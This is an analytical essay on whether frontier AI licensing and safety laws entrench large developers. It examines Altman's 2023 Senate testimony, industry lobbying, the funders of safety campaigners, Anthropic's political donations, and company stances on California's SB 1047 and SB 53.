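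Altman added that small developers would still have to comply with some rules, because a smaller model can also cause great harm, but he did not say which rules.

Ossoff pressed Altman on which models should need a license. Altman thought a threshold based on training computation would be easiest, but he preferred one based on what a model can do. His examples were models that can help create new biological agents and models that can influence a person's behavior or beliefs. Earlier in the hearing he had told Senator Josh Hawley that AI models' ability to manipulate and persuade was already one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. An agency that applied the influence test strictly might have required licenses for models that were already on sale or free to download.

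A capability threshold also covers smaller companies over time. Suppose an agency requires a license for any model as capable as one that now costs $40 million to train, and better methods and cheaper chips halve the cost of reaching that level every year. After three years, a start-up could train such a model for $5 million and would still need a license. A threshold based on computation has the same problem if the agency keeps lowering it, which Altman said might be necessary as developers found more efficient algorithms. The agency could raise the threshold once a capability became common, but that would be hard to defend for a model that helps design pathogens, because lower training costs don't make it safer. A company that wanted a moat and a person worried about pathogens would therefore want the same clause.

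Senator Cory Booker asked about the concentration of power in a few companies. Altman expected only a small number to train the most advanced models because of the resources required. He saw both dangers and benefits in this, including that the government would have fewer companies to watch, but said there had to be enough of them to give consumers a choice. He seemed sincere about wanting an open market, though he expected smaller businesses to benefit mainly by building products on top of models like OpenAI's, which would make them OpenAI's customers.

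### What IBM and Marcus wanted

Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology. In her written statement, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), she compared AI to a wrench, which can assemble a desk or an airplane. The rules for each depend on what people use it for, and hardly at all on the wrench. She wanted the strictest rules for uses such as credit, housing, employment and policing, where companies would have to test for bias.

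Graham asked her whether the country needed an AI agency, and she said she didn't think so. When he asked about licenses, she said some AI tools might need one. Later, under friendlier questioning from Booker, she agreed that she could imagine the need for a specialized agency. IBM then took a harder line, opposing any AI licensing regime in a policy statement carried by IT-Online. It argued that licensing would raise costs, disadvantage small and open-source developers, and risk "creating a form of regulatory capture".

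IBM had interests of its own. Rules on uses of AI fall mainly on the companies that deploy it with the public, and Montgomery (2023) described IBM's exposure to consumer products as limited in her follow-up answers, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*. She also asked for federal preemption of state laws and for enforcement by agencies instead of private lawsuits. Three weeks earlier, she had told Blumenthal he was exactly right when he suggested that her idea of a duty of care fitted a private right to sue.

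She also wanted a law requiring developers to disclose technical information about their models and training data. IBM already gave its clients such information in "AI Factsheets", while Marcus complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had been trained on. A disclosure law would have cost IBM little and OpenAI considerably more. Nobody at the hearing accused IBM of building a moat, though this proposal fits Salop and Scheffman's description of a useful standard at least as well as Altman's licensing proposal.

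Marcus, who had no model to sell, asked for more than either company. He wanted a cabinet-level organization, a safety review modeled on drug approval before any system reached something like 100 million people, and an agency with the power to recall products. He had also proposed an international agency, and thought companies might support one to avoid training a separate expensive model for each of 190 countries. That would be a commercial motive for regulation unrelated to shutting out rivals.

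Marcus brought up regulatory capture. After Altman listed the risks of an agency, Marcus said he agreed with all of them and added another, that government might appear to act while "we just keep out the little players". He still supported the agency. He also told the senators that Altman's sincerity about the dangers was obvious when sitting next to him. That is only an impression, but Marcus had just described the technology companies' preferred plan as "Trust us" and asked why anyone should.

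Some senators doubted that an agency would stay independent. Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they are supposed to regulate, and he proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more. Blumenthal, who supported new rules, warned that without enough money and scientific expertise an agency would be no match for the companies' scientists. The problem had already come up when Kennedy asked who would be qualified to run the agency and Altman offered to send him names.

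### A divided industry

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, came closest to Altman's position. Shortly after the hearing, it published a blueprint that called for a new agency to license "highly capable" models, according to Axios (2023). Guha and colleagues note that Microsoft also wanted licenses for the data centers that host such models. That would have raised costs for Microsoft's own cloud business, but it could also have protected that business, because a smaller cloud company without a license could not have hosted those models.

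Google, by contrast, recommended in a June 2023 filing to the Commerce Department that existing regulators each oversee AI in their own sector, with technical guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It argued against a single "Department of AI".

This counts against the idea that licensing would clearly have benefited large companies. Google could have afforded a license as easily as OpenAI, and it had just as much reason to worry about start-ups. It may have had more to lose, since a single agency regulating all AI would have had power over most of Google's products. If so, the benefit of a license depended on a company's position, as it did for the large developers in the invented market described earlier.

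Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified before the same subcommittee on July 25. He warned that within two or three years AI systems might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He asked for better security for chips and models, public money to improve how AI systems are measured, and rigorous safety tests that new models would have to pass before release.

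Amodei emphasized licenses less than Altman had, but a developer whose model failed such a test would be in the same position as one without a license. Guha and colleagues point out that these categories overlap. Some registration schemes require government approval and so work as licenses. In July, a group that included OpenAI researchers also proposed licensing the wide release of the most capable models, and possibly their development, and compared this to drug regulation.

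Drug reviews give an idea of how long AI developers might wait for approval. Guha and colleagues report that the Food and Drug Administration's median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018, down from 2.8 years for all applications between 1986 and 1992. They doubt that such timelines would suit frontier models. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4 had taken more than six months, so adding a 10-month review would have more than doubled the delay before release. A moat of this kind would therefore also hold back an incumbent's own models considerably.

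### The licensing bills

Two Senate proposals included licenses, and they would have affected competition in nearly opposite ways. In July 2023 Graham and Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill to create a commission that would license dominant technology platforms, including those offering generative AI. As Guha and colleagues describe it, a company would need a license only above certain thresholds for monthly users and annual sales. A licensed company's top executives would have to certify every year that it obeyed a list of rules, including a ban on anti-competitive practices. Start-ups would not need a license until they became dominant, so the bill could hardly have served as a moat against them.

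In September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that would have created an independent body to license companies that deploy sophisticated general-purpose models or AI for high-risk situations. Applicants would have had to register their models, test them before deployment, manage risks and data, report incidents and accept audits. Because coverage depended on the type of model and its use rather than the size of the company, a small developer with a sophisticated model could have needed a license. Days later, Microsoft's president, Smith (2023), in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, told the subcommittee that the framework was "a strong and positive step". Microsoft thus welcomed the proposal more likely to burden small competitors. But it had asked for licensing of highly capable models before either proposal appeared, and only the framework resembled that request.

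### "We have no moat"

The word "moat" entered the debate through a Google researcher's leaked memo, titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". The newsletter SemiAnalysis published it on May 4, 2023, twelve days before the hearing. The researcher argued that outside developers were catching up with both companies at very low cost. Many of these developers were building on LLaMA, a Meta model whose parameters had leaked in March. If the researcher was right, the big companies could not count on better technology to protect them from competitors.

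Critics linked the memo to the hearing and said that a company with no moat in the market was asking the government to create one. The argument makes some economic sense, because free models competed with OpenAI's product and a licensing requirement could have stopped developers from releasing new free models above the threshold.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The memo gives one Google employee's opinion, not that of OpenAI's managers, and Google then opposed a single AI regulator even though its employee had this worry. The memo shows a possible motive for requesting regulation in May 2023, but Altman had already called on governments to regulate advanced AI in an essay in early 2015, before OpenAI existed and had any market to protect.

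Guha and colleagues cite the researcher's memo when they warn that thresholds based on a model's size or training computation may quickly go out of date, because smaller models keep improving. A license requirement with a fixed threshold would then miss the cheap open models that OpenAI supposedly feared.

### The accusations

The investor Marc Andreessen made the charge in Yandle's terms in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described the Baptists as people who truly believed that AI threatened humanity, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would profit if regulation created a cartel of approved AI companies, protected from competition by start-ups and open source. He also counted as bootleggers some apparent Baptists whom universities or campaign groups paid to criticize AI. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, citing the American banking reform of 2010,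 after which the largest banks grew larger.

Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, described a general pattern and did not examine the thresholds Altman had proposed three weeks earlier. He also changed Yandle's theory by expecting the Baptists to end up with only a cartel, whereas in Yandle's original example they got the Sunday bar closures they wanted. Andreessen's banking example is also less clear-cut than he suggested, since Peltzman viewed the banking reforms more favorably.

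Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was mainly concerned about open source. Fortune (2023) reports that he worried other scientists' "doomsday scenarios" were helping people who wanted to ban open-source research. This complaint was about effects, and it could be right even if all those scientists were sincere. In October 2023 LeCun also made an accusation about motives, writing that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were lobbying for regulatory capture. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, and that governments needed to start discussing the risks of very powerful AI early.

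The same month, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. He thought burdensome licensing would damage innovation without making AI safer. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about this threat. His case shows that a person can believe in the threat without trying to protect a company's profits, but Ng's point was about why a company would repeat the belief to legislators.

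In December, Chris Padilla, who led IBM's government affairs team, made a similar complaint, telling Fortune that raising fears about open-source innovation was "a classic regulatory capture approach". IBM and LeCun's employer both had a commercial interest in open models. That doesn't refute their complaint, just as OpenAI's interest doesn't refute the case for safety rules.

OpenAI had addressed the open-source charge before most of these critics made it. On May 22, six days after the hearing, it wrote in a post on the governance of superintelligence that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a significant capability threshold without licenses or audits, as Altman had told the Senate. OpenAI did not specify where the threshold would be or who would move it, which small developers most needed to know.

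### What Yandle himself wrote

Yandle was more careful about motives than the people who borrowed his theory. In his 2024 Reason essay, *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, he wrote that Altman's appeal "may well be altruistic" and asked who could know. But he thought it also revealed a potential bootlegger, because OpenAI could gain a first-mover advantage by helping set the standards for everyone else.

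Altman's testimony at the hearing gives some support to this version of the moat charge, and more than it gives to any other. When Hawley asked about a six-month pause in AI development, Altman said he preferred safety standards, and said of those OpenAI had used to release GPT-4, "we want to build on those". A law based on OpenAI's existing tests would have required little new work from OpenAI and would have slowed any rival that tested less. But a regulator who knew nothing about OpenAI's profits might have started from the same tests, since few companies had developed any.

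Other parts of the essay are less convincing. Yandle suggested that Microsoft and Google were also potential bootleggers who had heard Altman's call, but Google proposed spreading regulation across agencies as an alternative to Altman's license. Yandle also attributed both the moral appeal and the commercial interest to Altman, whereas his original theory needed two distinct groups. Altman was not the only person to make the moral appeal, since Yandle himself mentions a statement on the risk of extinction that scores of others signed.

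Yandle worried more about cooperation. He expected companies, officials and campaigners to meet continually under the new forms of AI regulation, including "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products together with regulators. Competitors could learn what the others were developing, and might then compete less. Although he had spent years criticizing traditional command-and-control regulation, he thought it would leave companies more freedom to respond to the market. His objection to cooperation applies to joint bodies that write standards, which Altman had also proposed, and it would hold even if the law exempted every small company.

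### OpenAI's lobbying in Europe

In June 2023 *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act. The magazine had obtained European Commission documents, including a paper that OpenAI sent to officials in September 2022. European lawmakers were then considering whether to treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", which would have brought strict legal duties. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not classify general-purpose models as inherently high-risk and gave their developers fewer duties. *TIME* noted that Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, so OpenAI's influence on the result is hard to judge.

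The story is poor evidence that OpenAI was building a moat. OpenAI asked for lighter duties on all general-purpose models, including its competitors', and a company that wanted to raise rivals' costs would have had reason to welcome the stricter text. The story fits much better with the charge that OpenAI praised regulation in general but resisted the specific rules that would have bound it soonest. Many readers took it as proof that Altman's testimony was insincere. At the hearing, Blumenthal had said that industries often tell Congress they favor rules, but not the ones under discussion, though he thought the AI companies' willingness was genuine.

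The lobbying could have burdened smaller companies in one way, by shifting work from the developers of general models to the businesses, many of them small, that use those models for hiring, lending or medicine. IBM's proposed rules on uses would have shifted the burden the same way. But the businesses that use OpenAI's models are its customers, and making its product more expensive to use would not protect it from competitors.

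OpenAI told *TIME* that it had sent the paper at the request of European policymakers, that the draft law had changed a great deal since then, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The company could also have argued that its positions were consistent, since it opposed heavy duties on GPT-3 in Brussels, and in Washington Altman asked for licenses only for much more powerful models. A skeptic would answer that this position was convenient for OpenAI, which would face only light rules at present, with strict ones left for future models.

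On the day of the hearing, Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research center, said Altman's suggestions did not go far enough and should have included limits on AI in policing and on the use of biometric data. She also noted that he showed no sign of slowing down the development of ChatGPT. Her complaint was almost the reverse of Andreessen's, which was that Altman was asking for rules that would crush competitors.

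### What became of licensing

In July 2023 Axios reported that licensing was gaining support in Congress, and that smaller companies and researchers feared it would shut them out. Neither the Warren–Graham bill nor the Blumenthal–Hawley framework became law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests but did not make them seek permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

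Expert opinion had moved away from licenses by then. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) called them impractical and anti-competitive, but still recommended technical and behavioral standards for AI and a dedicated regulator to enforce them. This would have kept two of Altman's three requests. Altman's message was very different when he returned to the Senate in May 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and by then the main legislative fights had moved to the states.

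The idea still had support in Congress in September 2025, when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar developers from deploying the most advanced AI systems unless they took part in a federal testing program. But by December 2026 Congress had not enacted a licensing requirement for AI models, so there is no record to show who would have received a license, how long applicants would have waited, or which competitors would have given up.

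## Who are the moral campaigners, and who funds them?

The campaigners for frontier AI laws are mostly small nonprofits, university scientists and former employees of AI companies. Critics say the bootleggers fund these Baptists, and Anthropic has given $40 million to one group that campaigns for such laws. But the older groups got most of their money from philanthropists, and several campaigners have fought Anthropic or OpenAI in public.

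### What the campaigners ask for

In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help draft it and organize support. Three groups sponsored SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The first was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that published the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The second was Encode, which students started in 2020 to oppose a ballot measure on using algorithms in bail decisions. The third was Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic inequality. Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, which became law in 2025.

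SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The bills that Newsom signed in 2026 still contain no such "kill switch", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 included plans for a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. A group that wanted to protect large developers from competition would have had no reason to ask for such a cluster.

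Some academics want much stricter limits on AI than any company does. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, testified beside Dario Amodei in July 2023. Russell asked for licenses and for any system that copied itself or broke into other computers to be taken off the market. In 2025 both men signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. The signers wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. No frontier developer has asked for such a ban. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, although he wants laws to limit its speed.

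A ban would hurt the leading developers most, so its supporters make poor partners for them, but it could help a company that is behind. Elon Musk signed the institute's earlier letter in March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. He was setting up his own AI company, xAI, that month, and a pause would have given it time to catch up. Bengio and Russell, who had no such company, also signed.

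Whistleblowers have risked the most for their views. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies called for protecting staff who warn the public about risks. SB 53 gave such staff some protection, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify. In 2026 an Anthropic researcher's resignation led Representative Ted Lieu to repeat his call for a federal kill-switch rule, according to IAPP.

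### The philanthropists

The best-known funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The table lists some of the largest known gifts, including one from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI.

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million |
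| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Russell's research center at Berkeley | $5.6 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit | $30 million |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum | Future of Life Institute | About $665 million in cryptocurrency |
| 2022 | FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed | Center for AI Safety | $6.5 million |
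| 2022–2023 | Open Philanthropy | Center for AI Safety | More than $9 million |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million |
| May–June 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive and staff | Public First, a super PAC | About $3.15 million |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million |

Open Philanthropy had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Its 2017 grant to OpenAI gave Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, a seat on OpenAI's board, which he kept until 2021. When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it disclosed that Karnofsky lived in the same house as Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021, and Moskovitz was one of its first investors. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025.

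Critics infer that Open Philanthropy paid for a campaign that would benefit its friends' company and its main donor's investment. The dates count against this as an explanation of how the campaign began, because Open Philanthropy was already making AI safety grants in 2015, before OpenAI existed and six years before Anthropic did. The 2017 grant also went from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI, which is the reverse of a bootlegger subsidizing Baptists.

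A person who believed AI was dangerous might well fund campaigners, invest in the developer that seemed most careful, and have friends who worked there. These ties are therefore weak evidence of a profit motive, though they do not rule one out. Moskovitz later moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle, which reduced his personal stake in the company's success.

Campaigners can also have their own businesses. While the legislature was considering SB 1047 in 2024, critics pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells AI safety testing and could have profited from the bill's audit requirement. Hendrycks then gave up his shares. The complaint was fair, and it concerned a small testing company rather than a frontier developer.

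### The congressional fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that received nearly $3 million to start the program and paid the fellows' salaries. Some fellows worked for senators leading the effort to write AI laws. Critics told Politico that the network drew attention from present harms such as bias to remote catastrophes, and that the licensing it favored would help OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon denied using its fellows to promote particular policies.

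Outside funders have long paid for congressional staff, and AI companies have done so more directly. In December 2023, Politico reported that the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed six AI fellows in Congress with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. These companies would have to obey the laws the fellows worked on. If funding a fellow buys influence, this arrangement was at least as troubling as Horizon's.

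The stories showed that the donors had access to Congress. To show capture, a critic would also have to find a clause that a fellow changed and a company that profited from the change. The 2023 licensing proposals are a poor example because none became law.

### Anthropic's gifts

Anthropic's money fits the critics' account much better, because here a frontier developer pays campaigners directly. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, started Public First Action in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules. Anthropic gave it $20 million on February 12, 2026, explaining that "vast resources" had gone to groups on the other side, as The Spokesman-Review reports. Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million on July 21, arguing that transparency laws were no longer enough and that governments should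 be able to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

It is hard to establish how far Public First Action depends on Anthropic, because the law does not require the group to name its donors. The group said on June 30 that it had raised more than $80 million, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Anthropic had given nothing since February. Anthropic's share of the total was therefore at most a quarter at that point. Its second gift would have raised that to about 40 percent if nobody else had given in the meantime. Some of the anonymous donors may own Anthropic stock, in which case the company and its shareholders together account for more of the money.

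Neither gift can pay for efforts to elect or defeat a candidate. *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, explains that the money could still buy an advertisement urging a politician to "stand strong for AI safeguards", since this does not tell viewers how to vote. A nonprofit of this kind may also spend money on elections as long as that isn't its main activity, so a large gift for public education lets it spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

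Public First Action has tried to win over both parties. It started a $15 million project to build support among conservatives, according to Baeza Garcia's *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (2026). Reuters found in election records that the group's associated political committees have supported Republicans such as Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Democrats such as Brian Poindexter, a House candidate in Ohio (*Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, 2026).

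Anthropic's employees can give to candidates and to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections. Amodei gave $1 million to the super PAC Public First on May 4, 2026. From election filings, The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026) lists four more gifts:

- Peter Lofgren gave $999,900.
- Shauna Kravec gave $500,000.
- Jan Leike gave $400,000.
- A fourth employee, named Joseph in the filings, gave $250,000.

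These gifts and Amodei's total $3,149,900. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks political money, reports $5,000 more. The difference may be a small gift from a fifth employee, since the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* mentions five employees besides Amodei. By Citation Needed's figures, people at Anthropic gave almost two-thirds of the $4.9 million this super PAC had raised.

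These employees may believe in the cause, own shares that would rise if Anthropic did well, or both. Leike's history suggests that he believes in it, since he resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and publicly complained that the company had put products ahead of safety. According to Transformer's *AnthroPAC*, employees have also given $403,937 to AnthroPAC, a separate committee that Anthropic set up in April 2026. It gives to candidates of both parties, as many large corporations' committees do, and each employee can contribute at most $5,000 a year.

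Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts this spending most broadly. It adds Anthropic's gifts to those of OpenAI's leaders and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, for a total of more than $180 million, and argues that a few rich donors are drowning out ordinary voters. That could be true even though the donors disagree. But the total combines money for and against stricter AI laws, so it cannot show that the industry is buying one particular kind of law.

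Anthropic's gifts look like the subsidies in Shogren's model, in which bootleggers pay for the Baptists' lobbying. They would look the same if Anthropic's managers believed what they said about the risks. The gifts came too late to explain why the campaign exists, since SB 53 was already law. But they will make this argument from timing weaker in future, because a growing part of the campaign now depends on the fortunes of one company.

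### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized the company, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies. OpenAI asked whether Elon Musk was funding or directing them. It was defending itself against a lawsuit in which Musk was trying to stop it from becoming a for-profit business.

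That October, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena while he and his wife were having dinner. It demanded his private messages about SB 53, which Encode was then trying to get through the legislature. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was behind it. That was a reasonable question about the lawsuit, but it hardly explains the demand for messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great".

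OpenAI was in effect making its own bootleggers-and-Baptists accusation, with Musk's xAI as the company that would profit. Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million ten years earlier, so the suspicion had some basis in that case. Encode and the Midas Project denied that he funded them. OpenAI's subpoenas are good evidence that these groups were not working for OpenAI, but they are no evidence either way about whether the groups were working for Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53.

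### The reaction to Anthropic's draft bill

A better test of safety advocates' independence from Anthropic came on October 16, 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft of a federal safety law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only through a court and only to prevent an imminent catastrophe, and it would have overridden some state laws. If safety advocates depended on Anthropic, they had good reason to welcome the draft or keep quiet.

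Many of the campaigners attacked Anthropic's draft bill within days. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, collected their objections and added his own. He judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July.

- Calvin said that the draft made him "viscerally angry". A judge would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer and users, but the draft did not mention the harm that the public might suffer if the model stayed available.
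- Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, objected that the outside evaluators would need no license. He expected them to compete for developers' business with the cheapest and least demanding audits.
- Nat Purser of AVERI, the auditing institute, complained that the draft would remove state safety laws without creating federal rules that could change as AI advanced.

Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was more worried about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, also criticized the draft. Public First Action's Democratic committee had begun supporting his campaign for Congress in February with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Bores had lost his primary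 by October, so he had less to fear from offending a donor, but his criticism still counts against the idea that the money bought his support.

Anthropic gave way on some points. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The new wording would clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said it was probably time to reconsider how much harm a model had to threaten before the government could act.

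Cimino conceded little on blocking models. He defended a meaningful standard of proof in court as protection against abuse, but agreed that the standard must not be so high that the government never used the power. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards. He granted that officials might abuse the power, but thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first.

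The advocates seem to have judged the draft by standards they already held. In July, Bullock had applied the same test to a bill that no company had written, an earlier version of Obernolte and Trahan's bill. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but concluded that it would do more harm than good because it would preempt state laws.

The test is incomplete, however, because the critics Hashim quotes did not speak for Public First Action, which has accepted $40 million and has the most to lose by offending Anthropic. Encode's anger shows that Encode is independent, but it is little evidence of whether Public First Action is.

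Independent campaigners can still be part of a coalition in Yandle's sense, since the allies in the scrubber case also fought each other over the emissions ceiling. Anthropic and its critics likewise agreed that outside evaluators should test frontier models, but disagreed about who could be an evaluator and how easily the government could block a model. The critics' version would probably cost developers more. If small developers had to meet it too, it could give a large company a bigger advantage than Anthropic's version would.

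In November Amodei published principles for legislation that included evaluators working inside the companies and limits on how fast AI systems could improve themselves. These went well beyond the October draft and were closer to what the advocates wanted. The criticism may have pushed him in that direction, but it was not the only cause, since he had already proposed embedded evaluators and a slower pace of development before the draft leaked. Cimino said Anthropic was still working out whether the ideas on pace could become law.

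## Which companies backed and which fought the frontier AI bills?

Between 2024 and 2026, investors in small AI developers opposed the frontier AI bills, while the largest developers supported them only about half the time. Most of the largest developers opposed California's SB 1047, the most demanding of the state bills. This record only partly fits the moat theory, which holds that AI safety laws protect large companies from small ones, and so predicts that the largest developers will support these laws and that small developers and their investors will oppose them.

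### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its final text covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered modified versions of those models if the changes used enough computation and cost more than $10 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million in damage.

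These thresholds excluded small developers and even Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model Meta had released by then, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train.

Anthropic's view changed as the bill was amended. On July 23, 2024, it wrote to the legislature that it would support the bill with amendments. It objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had happened, and to a new state agency that would issue guidance in a field where nobody yet knew the best practices. It wanted companies to write their own safety plans and to be liable if a catastrophe occurred and the plan had been inadequate.

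In August legislators dropped the agency, the criminal penalties for perjury, and most of the attorney general's power to seek fines before any harm occurred. On August 21 Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He never formally endorsed the bill. In an August 2026 post on X, he recalled that Anthropic had been "ambivalent" about it and had objected that its threshold was too low.

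The changes Anthropic requested lowered the cost of complying with the bill for every covered developer, including its competitors, which would be unusual for a company trying to raise rivals' costs. The emphasis on self-written plans suited Anthropic, which had published one in September 2023. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published plans by the summer of 2024, so the change would have given Anthropic an advantage only over developers without one, such as Meta and xAI.

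OpenAI opposed the bill even after the amendments. Jason Kwon wrote to Wiener, also on August 21, that rules on frontier models should come from the federal government, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticized a single provision, and that companies could not escape the bill by leaving the state because it applied to anyone doing business there. OpenAI's position was hard to reconcile with Altman's testimony the year before, since SB 1047 required less than the license he had proposed. But Kwon's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's call for a federal agency.

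Google and Meta also sent Wiener critical letters. Meta had the clearest commercial reason to object, because it gave its models away. If someone cheaply modified a covered Meta model and used it to cause a disaster, the bill could have held Meta responsible for failing to take reasonable care.

Elon Musk supported the bill. On August 26 he wrote that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass it, and said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. xAI was then building one of the world's largest computing clusters and would soon have trained a model covered by the bill. Musk may have had a competitive motive, since he was suing OpenAI and xAI was trying to catch up with it. But the bill would have put the same duties on both companies, and xAI had less of the required safety work in place.

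The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill. So did the start-up incubator Y Combinator, with a letter that more than 100 start-ups signed. They argued that legal risk for the developers of open models would eventually hurt the small companies that build on those models. This argument was more careful than the claim that the bill regulated start-ups directly. More than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign the bill.

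Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. That limit protected small developers from the bill, but he argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

### SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required much less. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The bill does not ban risky releases or require developers to be able to shut a model down, and legislators removed a requirement for outside audits shortly before the final vote. The computation threshold is 10^26 operations, as in SB 1047, but most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

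Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, 2025. It had proposed something similar two months earlier in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), which noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had frameworks like its own. Anthropic argued that a law would stop developers from withdrawing these voluntary disclosures as models became more powerful.

This argument reveals a commercial interest. If one company spends money on safety and publishes the results, a competitor can save money by doing neither, and a legal minimum removes that option. But the gain would come at the expense of OpenAI, Google or Meta, not start-ups, and it would be small given compliance costs.

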